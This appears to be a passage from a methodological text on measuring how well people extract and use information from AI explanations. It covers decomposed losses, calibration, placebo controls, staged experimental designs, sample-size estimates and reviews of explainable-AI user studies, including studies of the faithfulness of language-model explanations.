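Use loss = (RQ − behavioural score) / (RV − R0)

The behavioural score is the average that the participant's own actions earn. Both losses are shares of the value of information, and Wu and colleagues call them "belief loss" and "optimization loss". The first name is a little misleading, since the participant above has mistaken beliefs but no belief loss.

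The extraction loss and the use loss can add up to more than 100%. Someone who gets the highlights backwards, accepting predictions with implausible highlights and checking the rest, averages 0.512. Her calibrated score is still 0.788 because a colleague could do the opposite of what she does, so she has no extraction loss and a use loss of 314%.

As that example shows, researchers can calculate a calibrated score from decisions instead of reports. With only two actions, though, this reveals little about anyone who beats the baseline. A colleague who sees only a person's decisions can copy them, reverse them, accept everything or check everything. Copying and reversing together take each action once on every prediction, so their average scores must add up to the same total as accepting everything and checking everything, which is 1.30. If copying scores more than 0.70, reversing scores less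 than 0.60, and copying is the best option. The person's calibrated score is then the same as her behavioural score, and all of her shortfall counts as extraction loss, whatever caused it. The colleague can learn nothing from the decisions of someone who accepts everything, so Carla, the clerk who knew exactly which letters were suspicious, would appear to have learned nothing.

Decisions can be enough to divide the shortfall when there are many possible actions. In the bus study, participants chose a minute from 0 to 30 to arrive at the stop, and Wu and colleagues calibrated those choices. Under the three scoring rules, the choices contained at least 80%, 65% and 61% of the value of information, except that choices made with a display that showed no uncertainty contained only 47% under the second rule. Participants could mostly tell one arrival forecast from another, and much of their shortfall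 was use loss. People who saw the forecast as an interval had the most trouble choosing a good time, and those who saw a cumulative curve, which gives the chance that the bus has come by each minute, had the least.

### Splitting use loss

Use loss still combines two problems. A participant may state probabilities at the wrong level, or may state good ones and then act against them. Wu and colleagues say they can't separate the two problems because nobody measured participants' beliefs between the display and the decision.

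If participants do report probabilities, one more score is enough. The *report score* is what a participant would have earned by taking the best action for each probability she stated, which is her average under the induced scoring rule. Use loss then divides as follows:

Updating loss = (RQ − report score) / (RV − R0)

Action loss = (report score − behavioural score) / (RV − R0)

Adding the two cancels the report score and leaves use loss. This second split isn't in the paper by Wu and colleagues, but it follows from their definitions by simple algebra.

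Hullman and colleagues give a longer list of ways to lose points. A participant can start from the wrong prior, misread the display, fail to combine the two as Bayes' rule requires, or choose badly given the resulting belief. They credit Wu and colleagues with separating misreading the display from choosing badly, and leave it to future work to establish when researchers can estimate all four losses. They use "updating loss" only for failures to apply Bayes' rule, while here the term covers anything that puts the reports at the wrong level, including a wrong prior.

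This affects how researchers should describe the result. A participant who never learned the error rate and assumes it is 10% should report 31% for implausible highlights and 3% for plausible ones. If she does, she has reasoned correctly from that assumption, but her updating loss is 100%. Jessica Hullman acknowledges this complication in her blog post on the method.

*Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024) has the same difficulty in a different setting. In its experiment, people allocated extra measurements among queries of noisy, privacy-protected data and then reported forecasts. The researchers could isolate the loss from poor allocation by calculating what a rational agent would earn with each participant's own allocation. The remaining "reporting loss" could come from a missing prior, non-Bayesian updating or misreading the display, and they could not tell which.

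The right division also depends on the question. For example, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell signals apart.

### Four users of the same highlights

The participant from the start of the section is user B in this table. All four users see the same 100 predictions.

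| User | Reported chance of error | What the user does | Calibrated score | Report score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 30% | Accepts everything | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| B | 35% if implausible, 25% if plausible | Accepts everything | 0.788 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| C | 63% if implausible, 10% if plausible | Accepts everything | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.700 |
| D | 63% for half of the implausible highlights, otherwise 10% | Checks at 63%, accepts at 10% | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.744 |

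Dividing the gaps by the value of information, 0.088, gives the losses:

| User | Extraction loss | Updating loss | Action loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| D | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C make the same decisions and earn the same scores. A's reports never vary, so a colleague learns nothing from reading them. B's reports distinguish the two kinds of highlight, but anyone who took them literally would accept everything. C's reports are as good as the ideal user's, but she ignores them when she makes her decisions.

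D notices only a random half of the implausible highlights and treats the rest as plausible. Out of 100 predictions, she checks 19, for 11.4 points, and accepts 81, of which 63 are correct, so her average is 0.744. A second user who noticed every implausible highlight and reported 63%, but checked only half of the predictions with such highlights, would earn the same. The second user's loss would be action loss, and more visible highlights wouldn't help her.

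D is also overconfident. Of the 81 predictions to which she assigns a 10% chance of error, 18 are wrong, 6 with plausible highlights and 12 with implausible highlights that she missed. She should report 22%. The mistake does no harm because 22% is also below the 40% cut-off, so she should accept those predictions either way.

With other payoffs it would cause large losses. If checking scored 0.85, the cut-off would be 15%, and D should check the predictions she puts at 10%. The best use of her reports would then be to check everything, so her calibrated score would only equal the new baseline of 0.85. Extraction loss would rise to 100% and updating loss to 177%, although she would have read the same highlights and typed the same numbers. The losses therefore describe a person facing a particular decision problem and are a poor measure of how well she reads highlights in general.

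### Calibration and cut-offs

Updating loss is the swap regret of a participant's reports, divided by the value of information. In the theory of forecasting, *swap regret* is the most a decision-maker could gain by consistently replacing each forecast with some other number. User B's colleague makes such a replacement when she reads "35%" as "63%". *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that the best replacement is always the actual frequency of the event, so swap regret equals the gain from calibrating the forecasts.

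A set of forecasts is *calibrated* if events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) sets out a theorem that forecasts are calibrated exactly when someone relying on them alone would have no swap regret in any decision. The result has to cover every decision because, as D shows, someone can have no updating loss at a single cut-off and still be badly calibrated. Researchers who don't know what decisions people will face can calculate the largest swap regret across all decision problems with scores between 0 and 1, which Hu and Wu introduced as Calibration Decision Loss.

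Cut-offs also mean that a tiny change in forecasts can cause a large change in updating loss. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a place where it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day. These forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a constant 50% forecast, which would be calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% will make the wrong choice every day.

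In the classifier study, user B's updating loss would fall from 100% to zero if she reported 41% instead of 35% for implausible highlights. A six-point difference in her reports is too small to justify such different judgments of how well she uses the information. Researchers should publish the average report for each kind of highlight next to the losses, so that readers can see whether a large loss reflects a large or a small error.

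### What participants knew in a study of charts

Researchers need both estimates and decisions to see whether people act on what they report. Wu and colleagues found both in the fantasy-sports experiment from *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020). Each participant saw one of four kinds of chart, assigned at random, comparing the points a team was likely to score with and without a new player. The charts showed intervals containing 95% of the possible scores, smooth density curves, a "quantile dotplot" in which each of 20 dots stands for a 5% chance, or an animation of possible scores. Apart from attention checks, everyone did 16 trials with the average marked on the chart and 16 without. The analysis covers 622 people.

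On each trial, participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more points with the new player than without. They also decided whether to pay 1 million in game money for the player. The team could win an award worth 3.17 million, and had a 50% chance of winning it without the player. Participants received a bonus for good decisions but not for accurate estimates. After each trial, they learned whether they had won the award.

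Their estimates weren't very good. When the averages weren't marked, the typical error ranged from 8.6 percentage points with dotplots to 14.8 with intervals, and people generally underestimated how much the player would help. Yet many people with poor estimates still made good decisions, and the charts that led to the least biased estimates didn't lead to the least biased decisions. Kale and colleagues suspected that people used different rules of thumb for estimating and deciding.

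Wu and colleagues put both tasks on one scale, from the baseline of 1.57 million per decision to the benchmark of 1.77 million. Both values were the same for every kind of chart. By the stated payoffs, never hiring should earn 1.585 million, so the true baseline is slightly higher, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. Because of how the researchers generated the charts, each estimate corresponds to exactly one probability of winning and so implies a decision.

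Suppose the player would improve the score 80% of the time. The team would then have about an 88% chance of winning, above the 81.5% needed to justify the cost. If a participant estimates 70% instead of 80%, the implied chance of winning is only about 77%, so her estimate counts as a decision not to hire.

Scored this way, the estimates did worse than participants' actual decisions and were closer to the baseline. Wu and colleagues then sorted the estimates into bins two percentage points wide and calibrated them, which improved their score considerably. The decisions scored nearly as well as the calibrated estimates. Participants therefore chose nearly as well as the information in their estimates allowed, and the estimates captured much of the information in the charts. Participants who used the dotplots had the lowest extraction loss. Those who used the animation had the highest, perhaps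 because they stopped watching before they had seen enough.

Under the finer split, updating loss was substantial and action loss was negative, and the two roughly cancelled out. People were already deciding well, but an experimenter who had collected only their estimates might have concluded that they needed help understanding the charts well enough to decide.

Wu and colleagues blame the question more than the participants. The decision depended on the chance of winning, which was also easier to read off the charts than the chance of scoring more points than before. They suggest that asking how much the player would improve the chance of winning would have tested more fairly whether beliefs and decisions diverge. Not paying participants for their estimates may also have contributed.

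Wu and colleagues calculated the scores by simulating 100 repetitions of the experiment, using the statistical models that Kale and colleagues had fitted to the estimates and decisions. This smooths out chance variation in the original sample, but the results are only as good as the models. Wu and colleagues warn that a model that overfits the behaviour will distort the scores.

### How far to trust the numbers people state

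Action loss is negative whenever people would have done worse by following their own stated probabilities. User B would have a negative action loss if she kept reporting 35% and 25% but checked every prediction with an implausible highlight. Her updating loss would still be 100% and her action loss would be −100%, so her use loss would be zero. The 35% she reported probably wasn't a good measure of what she believed when she decided to check, since it would be odd to say that she updated badly and then made up for it by acting irrationally.

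Reports are therefore better evidence of which cases people can tell apart than of how likely they think each outcome is. Calibration needs only the first kind of evidence, so it would give the same result if user B wrote "red" and "blue" instead of 35% and 25%. The division between extraction loss and use loss remains valid even if a participant understates every probability in the same way, as long as different beliefs still lead to different reports.

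The division between updating loss and action loss assumes that participants' stated numbers reflect what they believe. This is more credible when the question concerns the state that determines the payoff and participants have a reason to answer honestly. Even then, a clearly negative action loss suggests that some of the updating loss may come from how people reported their beliefs. Checking individual participants also helps, because the average action loss could be zero if half of them ignore their own good reports and half outperform their bad ones.

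A positive action loss isn't conclusive either, since user C may have worked out the 63% only when someone asked for it.

Use loss can be negative too. Suppose someone reports 30% every time but checks whenever the highlight looks odd. Her reports contain no information and her decisions earn 0.788, so she has an extraction loss of 100% and a use loss of −100%. The researcher can prevent a negative use loss by grouping predictions by both the report and the decision. The colleague can then always copy the decision, so the calibrated score can't be lower than the behavioural score. Action loss can still be negative, because it depends on the reports alone.

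### Noise in the reports

Calibration can correct a consistent mistake but not a random one. Suppose a user knows everything the ideal user knows and acts on it, except that on a random fifth of trials she types the number that belongs to the other kind of highlight. When she reports 63%, only 48% of the predictions are now wrong, and when she reports 10%, 17% are. Her calibrated score is 0.733, so her extraction loss is 63%, even though she extracted all the information.

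Including her decisions, which are perfect, in the calculation would fix this. It wouldn't help if she made the same slips in her decisions, for example because she decides by looking at the number she has just typed. Hullman and colleagues count lapses of attention and reporting errors as optimization loss, which reasonably describes what went wrong. But the formula that Wu and colleagues use counts random lapses as belief loss, because a colleague who sees only the responses can't undo them.

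If the unpaid estimates in the study of charts were noisy, their calibrated score understates what participants had learned. The gap between what participants knew and what they used in their decisions might then be larger than it appears.

### Users who respond in opposite ways

Researchers rarely have enough trials from one person to calibrate that person's reports alone, so they pool everyone's. This is a problem if people mean different things by the same number. Suppose half the participants report 63% for implausible highlights and 10% for plausible ones, while the other half have misunderstood the display and do the reverse. Each person can tell the two kinds of highlights apart perfectly, but in the pooled data 30% of predictions are wrong whichever number people report, so the calibrated score is 0.700 and extraction loss is 100%.

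Complete reversals are probably rare, but people read the same display in different ways. In the study of charts, 442 participants gave usable descriptions of their strategies. Most relied on the distance between the two distributions, regardless of the uncertainty, and many switched strategies during the experiment. The same estimate could therefore be based on different features of the chart. Pooling participants' responses then combines cases that individual participants had distinguished, so some of their updating loss is counted as extraction loss.

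### How finely to group the reports

Calibrating each participant separately avoids this blurring but leaves few reports in each group. As with clusters of documents, a calculation based on small groups finds information where there is none. Suppose a participant's reports are random numbers, so that her true calibrated score is 0.700. A researcher who calculates it from the same reports used to find the error rates would get these results on average:

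| Reports in each group | Apparent calibrated score | Share of the information apparently extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.796 | 109% |
| 5 | 0.739 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.721 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.702 | 2% |

The second row covers someone who answers 20 questions and divides her answers equally among four different numbers. She would appear to have extracted almost half of what the highlight offers, even though she may not have looked at it. Use loss would be inflated by the same amount, which could lead the researcher to try to fix how people make decisions when they haven't read the display.

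Wider bins have the opposite fault. If a researcher groups all reports between 20% and 40% together, user B's reports of 35% and 25% fall into the same bin. Her calibrated score drops to 0.700 and her updating loss turns into extraction loss. Wu and colleagues chose bins of two percentage points to avoid overfitting, and they note that any grouping introduces some error.

The held-out check that Guo and colleagues use for images and text is a better safeguard. In a study with many short sessions, the researcher could also divide participants into a few groups that use the scale in similar ways, then calibrate each group separately. Held-out scores would show whether the extra groups reveal real information. The researcher should choose the bins and groups before looking at the losses, because someone who tries enough combinations can get almost any division between extraction and use.

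### Information that leaves no trace

User A reports 30% every time, and her extraction loss is 100%. She may never have looked at a highlight, or she may have studied every one, noticed which fell on page headers, and concluded that this had nothing to do with whether the label was right. No amount of data would distinguish between these two explanations.

The clerks Anna and Bilal differ in this way, but both would report a 20% chance of error for every letter. A calibrated score can detect information only if it changes what people report or do. The researcher has to change the experiment to find out whether someone read the display but didn't use it.

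## Experimental conditions that test one step at a time

The researcher could ask user A what the last highlight covered to find out whether she had overlooked the highlights or didn't know what they implied.

A researcher can also do one step of the task for participants and see whether their scores rise. If people decide better once someone tells them the chance of error, working out that chance was part of their difficulty.

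### A ladder of groups

In the classifier study, the researcher could assign participants at random to six groups. From the highlight group downwards, each group gets everything the group above it gets, plus one addition. The scores are invented:

| Group | What participants get | Average score | Share of the value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | The model's label | 0.700 | 0 |
| Placebo | The label and a highlight from another document | 0.696 | −4% |
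| Highlight | The label and the real highlight | 0.709 | 10% |
| Question | Also a question about what the highlight covers | 0.718 | 20% |
| Probability | Also a sentence such as "predictions with such highlights are wrong 63% of the time" | 0.753 | 60% |
| Rule | Also the instruction to check whenever the chance of error is above 40% | 0.779 | 90% |

The highlight group beats the label-only group by 0.009, which is the behavioural value of the highlight. Making people look at the highlight adds about the same amount. The largest gain comes from stating the chance of error, although participants could have worked it out from their instructions. The rule adds another 30%, because many people knew the chance of error but applied the wrong cut-off. The last 10% is missing because some participants ignore even an explicit rule. They may not believe the figures or may dislike overruling the model.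 Given these results, a designer should print the error rate beside the highlight before making the highlight brighter.

The order of the groups affects the size of each gain. The question alone doesn't help a participant who neither looks at the highlight nor knows what it implies, because she still can't interpret what she sees. So if the question doesn't raise scores, the researcher can't conclude that everyone was already looking. The answers to the question help the researcher interpret that result. If the question has four options and 55% of participants choose correctly, about 40% knew the answer and the rest guessed.

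The researcher can state the chance of error beside each highlight or only once, in the instructions. Participants don't need to look at the highlight if the statement is beside it, but if it appears only in the instructions, they have to look at each highlight and judge whether it is implausible. The difference in performance between the two versions shows how much people lose by overlooking or misjudging highlights.

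Another group could see the sentence without the highlight. If this group does as well as the probability group, the highlight adds nothing once people have the number, and a warning would work just as well.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but has no connection to the case. In the classifier study, the researcher can take each highlight from another document with the same label. Implausible highlights still appear 38% of the time, but only 30% of those predictions are wrong, the same rate as for the other predictions.

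Someone who checks whenever the placebo looks implausible averages 0.662, which is 0.038 less than she would get by accepting everything. Her lower score is evidence that she uses the highlights. It doesn't reflect poor judgement, because the researcher led her to expect that they were informative. In the invented results, one participant in ten checks this way, which is why the placebo group scores 0.696.

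For the same reason, comparing an explanation with a placebo can exaggerate its benefit. A participant who follows highlights scores 0.126 more with real highlights than with placebos, but only 0.088 more than with no highlights. The label-only group is the right comparison for measuring the benefit. The placebo group shows whether the benefit comes from the content of the highlights or from something else, such as people taking more care when the screen looks technical. A study of deception detection used random highlights as this kind of control.

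*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a placebo test of explanations written by a language model. Participants judged how large a prediction error was. Every condition included SHAP values and performance figures. One condition added a written explanation of the case at hand, and another added a placebo, which was an explanation of a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the real text and 45.8% with the placebo. The real text significantly raised confidence, and the placebo's effect on confidence fell just short of significance. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the test was imprecise. Its results are compatible with effects of the real text ranging from lowering the odds of a correct answer by a third to more than doubling them.

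*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that placebos are still rare in explainable AI. It reviews an earlier study of a system that recommended healthy choices, in which placebos changed people's reported trust as much as real explanations did.

### Practice with feedback

Few real users will be told the error rate for each kind of highlight, but many will see how their decisions turn out. The researcher can simulate this by giving another group 40 practice predictions and telling them after each one whether the label was wrong.

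About 15 of the 40 predictions would have implausible highlights. Even then, roughly 6% of participants would find that at most six of those 15 were wrong. That is within the 40% cut-off, so they would have little reason to start checking.

A label-only group needs the same practice, because people also learn things from feedback that have nothing to do with highlights. Someone who starts out accepting or checking at random can improve from 0.650 to 0.700 just by learning that accepting is usually the better choice. The researcher should therefore test whether the highlight helps more with practice than without it.

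Comparing the practice group with the probability group shows how feedback helps. If practice works better than stating the probability, people may trust their own experience more than a printed number, or the feedback may have made them look at the highlights. If practice works worse, people may need more of it.

### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 online participants. The experiments tested separately whether people could predict a model's output, follow the model when it was right, and correct it when it was badly wrong.

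Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a formula that added up the value of each feature. Some got a version that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one that used eight features. Half saw the formula's workings (for example, that each bathroom added $350,000), and half saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and both versions gave the same rounded predictions for typical apartments. Any difference in behaviour on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the formula.

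The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For each of 12 new apartments, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on typical apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than participants.

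The researchers placed two unusual apartments at the end. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. Showing people the model's workings made them stay closer to this inflated price, whether the model used two features or eight. For the other, a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the experimental groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

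A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there was a model. Those who saw how it worked were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had kept people from noticing the strange combination of rooms, and that pricing the apartments first had led them to notice it.

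The fourth experiment tested this by warning half of its 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again stayed closer to its inflated prices. With the warning, people corrected the model more whether or not they saw its workings, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

This is a good example of testing one step by doing it for people. But besides drawing attention to the odd combination, the warning told participants to take it into account, so it also supplied part of the interpretation. A smaller gap may also have remained for the more extreme of the two odd apartments (p = 0.10).

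The workings were the same for every apartment, so an ideal user who already knew how the facts and predictions related to prices would have gained nothing from seeing them. The experiments therefore tested whether the workings helped people who fell short of that ideal. The experiments don't show what effect practice with feedback had, because every participant received some. Participants were paid a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to study the formula.

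### Predicting the AI and making the decision

People can ignore an AI's answer when making their own decisions, but not when their task is to predict it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the same 24 photographs of food in two online experiments to test whether this difference matters.

In one experiment, 183 people saw the fat content of each plate of food and predicted whether a simulated AI would say it exceeded a given percentage. In the other, 102 people judged for themselves whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

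People who predicted the AI's answers were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and most preferred the similar plates. Most people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredients. Yet when the AI was wrong, these decision-makers answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% with ingredients. The prediction task alone would not have revealed this difference, and choosing the explanation most decision-makers preferred would have left them worse at catching the AI's errors.

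The experiments differed in other ways. Only the people predicting the AI saw the true fat content, and the people making decisions earned $5 instead of $2. Buçinca and colleagues therefore can't be sure the task alone caused the reversal in preferences, although they obtained the same main results when they repeated both experiments with nearly identical designs.

They also report that explanations raised decision accuracy from 68% to 74%. But only 19 people received the AI's recommendation without an explanation, compared with 65 who received both, and the significance test appears to treat their 2,016 answers as independent. That makes the gain look more certain than it is.

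### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In a simulation test, people predict a model's output. In *forward simulation*, they see a new input and predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the model's output and usually an explanation, and then predict what the model will do when the input changes.

In both tests, the state is the model's output, and users can know the output without knowing whether it is correct. Suppose the researcher in the classifier study hid the labels. A participant who saw the word "invoice" highlighted in a page header might correctly predict the label "finance" but not know whether the document belonged in that category. Simulation tests measure whether an explanation teaches people how a model behaves, which is only part of what they need to catch its errors.

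Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to design these tests so that users couldn't succeed for the wrong reasons. LIME, for example, usually reveals the model's output, so in the forward test they explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so that people couldn't do well by giving the right answer instead of predicting the model's.

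Hase and Bansal tested LIME, three other kinds of explanation and a combination of all four with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples without explanations, predicted the model's output on up to 32 new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and predicted the same outputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them.

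LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. Prototype explanations, which show a similar example, raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 10 points, give or take 9. None of the other gains was statistically significant. The main results contain 20 such comparisons, so about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they would answer correctly.

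Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement in the second round must come from the explanations is too strong, because the students had also practiced and, in the forward test, had studied the examples twice. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much practice alone contributes.

### Predicting language models from their explanations

Newer studies test whether a language model's explanation of its answer helps people predict its other answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. Explanations increased accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but they report no significance test for the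 gain in accuracy, and with 700 questions a two-point difference could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much harder to attribute to chance, and it is worrying if people became surer without becoming more accurate.

When language models instead of people made the predictions, on a larger set of questions, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people had answered, a language model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Replacing participants with language models in such tests would therefore be risky. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that language models acting as users can bypass the explanations.

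This limits what we can infer about people from the largest recent study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied the explanations of 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them descriptions of patients, employees or customers. Five models, some of which were also among the 18, predicted the answers. Mayne and colleagues divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

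(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible gain. These percentages are calculated as if perfect prediction were possible, but some models answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, one of these models, even a predictor that always chose the most likely answer could achieve only 77.8% of the gain. Its explanations produced 35.6%, or about 46% of what was attainable. The same problem is a reason to divide by the value of information instead of by the distance to a perfect score.

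Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced 28% to 33% of the possible gain, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations were consistently better, so they probably contain some information about the particular model. But most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have supplied. The researchers could not have found this by comparing the models' own explanations only with no explanation.

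In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women in the scenario swapped places.

Other studies examine whether explanations are accurate and whether readers interpret them correctly. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators check whether GPT-4 Turbo's outputs on new inputs matched what its explanations implied. They matched for 81% to 89% of the details in news summaries but only 51% to 59% in medical suggestions. Even a reader who understood the medical explanations perfectly would often have expected the wrong advice.

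*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked people which steps in a model's written reasoning had influenced later steps. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone could correctly answer a question about what such a text says and still misunderstand how the model used it.

### How the conditions can mislead

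If the researcher tests comprehension by asking after every prediction what the highlight covered, participants will start reading highlights in order to answer. The question group is meant to have this effect, but the highlight group should show what people do without prompting. The researcher can therefore ask the highlight group a single unannounced question after the last prediction.

Asking people to think aloud may itself change what they do. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while making the food decisions. Eight preferred the similar plates, like most people who had predicted the AI and unlike most who had made decisions silently. They plausibly suggest that describing their thoughts made participants engage more with the explanations, though 11 people are too few to confirm this.

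Information from one trial also carries over to the next. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate an apartment's price, showed them the model's prediction and asked for a revised estimate before moving on to the next apartment. People who could see the two-feature formula soon gave first estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen, probably because they had learned what a bathroom was worth. The researchers then changed the design to collect all the first estimates before introducing the model. In the classifier study, a participant who has read that 63% of predictions with implausible highlights are wrong can't forget it, so each person should be in only one group.

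Excluding participants after they have seen the explanation can create a false effect. Suppose that half of all participants are careful and accept every prediction, averaging 0.700, that the other half answer at random and average 0.650, and that the highlight has no effect on anyone. Both the label-only group and the highlight group then average 0.675. If the researcher removes everyone in the highlight group who can't say what the highlight covered, mostly careful people remain, and that group's average rises to about 0.700. The label-only group can't take the same test, so its careless members stay in and its average remains 0.675. The highlight therefore appears to provide 28% of the value of information.

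Excluding people after assigning them to groups can distort the comparison. Researchers can avoid this by screening people before assignment and then analysing everyone they assigned. Hase and Bansal removed two students who did badly on a test that covered the explanation method they had been given, so they could have removed more people from a group with a confusing method than from one with a clear method. Buçinca and colleagues also asked some of their screening questions after the task, but these were less likely to distort the comparison because the questions, such as "What color is the sky?", had nothing to do with the explanations.

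### How many people each comparison needs

The value of information limits how far apart the groups can be, provided that nobody in the weaker group does worse than the baseline. The researcher can therefore estimate the size of the study in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

7.85 × (V₁ + V₂) / *d*²

independent decisions, where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the scores in the two groups. Accepting everything has a variance of 0.210, and using the highlight ideally has a variance of 0.076. With *d* = 0.088, this gives the 290 decisions mentioned earlier.

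Neighbouring groups on the ladder are closer together than that. The table shows roughly how many participants each group would need if everyone made 20 decisions and each person either always used the highlight or never did:

| Comparison | Difference | Participants per group, scored by outcome | Participants per group, scored by expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight and question | 0.009 | 2,100 | 200 |
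| Question and probability | 0.035 | 120 | 20 |
| Probability and rule | 0.026 | 150 | 30 |

Much of the variation between participants' scores is luck. Someone who accepts a prediction with a plausible highlight usually scores 1 but sometimes 0, even though accepting was the right choice both times. The last column removes this luck by giving every such decision its expected score of 0.903. The calculation also assumes that everyone sees the same mix of highlights. Researchers can use expected scores whenever they know how signals and states are related.

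Researchers can also choose payoffs that make the explanation more valuable. For example, if checking scored 0.7 and responses were scored by outcome, comparing the question and probability groups would take about 65 participants per group instead of 120.

Real participants are less consistent than these invented ones, so a pilot is the best guide to how much their scores vary. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a pilot to choose a sample large enough to detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. Hase and Bansal had only 39 tests, some of them unfinished, across ten combinations of explanation and dataset. They caution readers about their wide intervals.

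A researcher who can run only three groups should keep the label-only, highlight and rule groups. The gap between the highlight and rule groups shows how much people would gain if they didn't have to find, interpret or weigh the information themselves. If that gap is small, there is little reason to add the groups in between.

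## Estimating how far people move their probabilities

User B reports a 35% chance of error for implausible highlights and 25% for plausible ones. She moves her estimate in the right direction both times, but not far. Her updating loss doesn't show how far she moves, because it depends only on which side of the cut-off her reports fall. Economists who study how people revise their beliefs use a smoother measure, which compares the size of a revision with the size Bayes' rule requires.

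### Weights on the prior and the evidence

The measure uses odds instead of probabilities. A 30% chance of error means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Implausible highlights appear on 80% of wrong predictions and 20% of correct ones, so they are four times as common on wrong predictions. This ratio of 4 is the *likelihood ratio*. By Bayes' rule, the odds of error after seeing implausible highlights are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is (0.3/0.7) × 4 ≈ 1.71, or a probability of 63%.

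Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of the prior are −0.847. An implausible highlight should add 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, and a plausible one should subtract the same amount. B's report of 35% has log-odds of −0.619, so she added only 0.228, about 16% of the right amount. When she reported 25%, she subtracted 0.251, about 18% of the right amount.

In *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (1980), the economist David Grether gave the prior and the evidence separate weights:

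log-odds of the report = *d* × log-odds of the prior + *b* × logarithm of the likelihood ratio

An ideal user has *b* = *d* = 1. Someone with *b* below 1 underreacts to the evidence, and someone with *d* below 1 neglects the prior. With *d* = 0.5, for example, a person treats a 10% error rate as if it were 25%. Researchers estimate both weights by regression from many reports. B's two reports give *b* = 0.17 and *d* = 1.01. But every prediction in the classifier study has the same 30% prior, so *d* might only reflect a general habit of typing low or high numbers. To estimate *d* properly, the researcher would have to run blocks of trials with different error rates and tell participants each block's rate.

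A low weight on the evidence may not make a user's decisions worse. Any weight above 0.32 would take B past the 40% cut-off for implausible highlights, and she would make the same decisions as the ideal user.

It also has several possible causes. The user from the earlier example who knows everything but types the wrong number on a random fifth of trials gets *b* = 0.6. If half the participants have a weight of 1 and the other half ignore the highlights, the pooled estimate is 0.5, although no participant has that weight. And if people shade their reports towards 50% as much as Danz and colleagues estimated, participants with perfect beliefs would appear to have *b* = 0.64 and *d* = 0.52.

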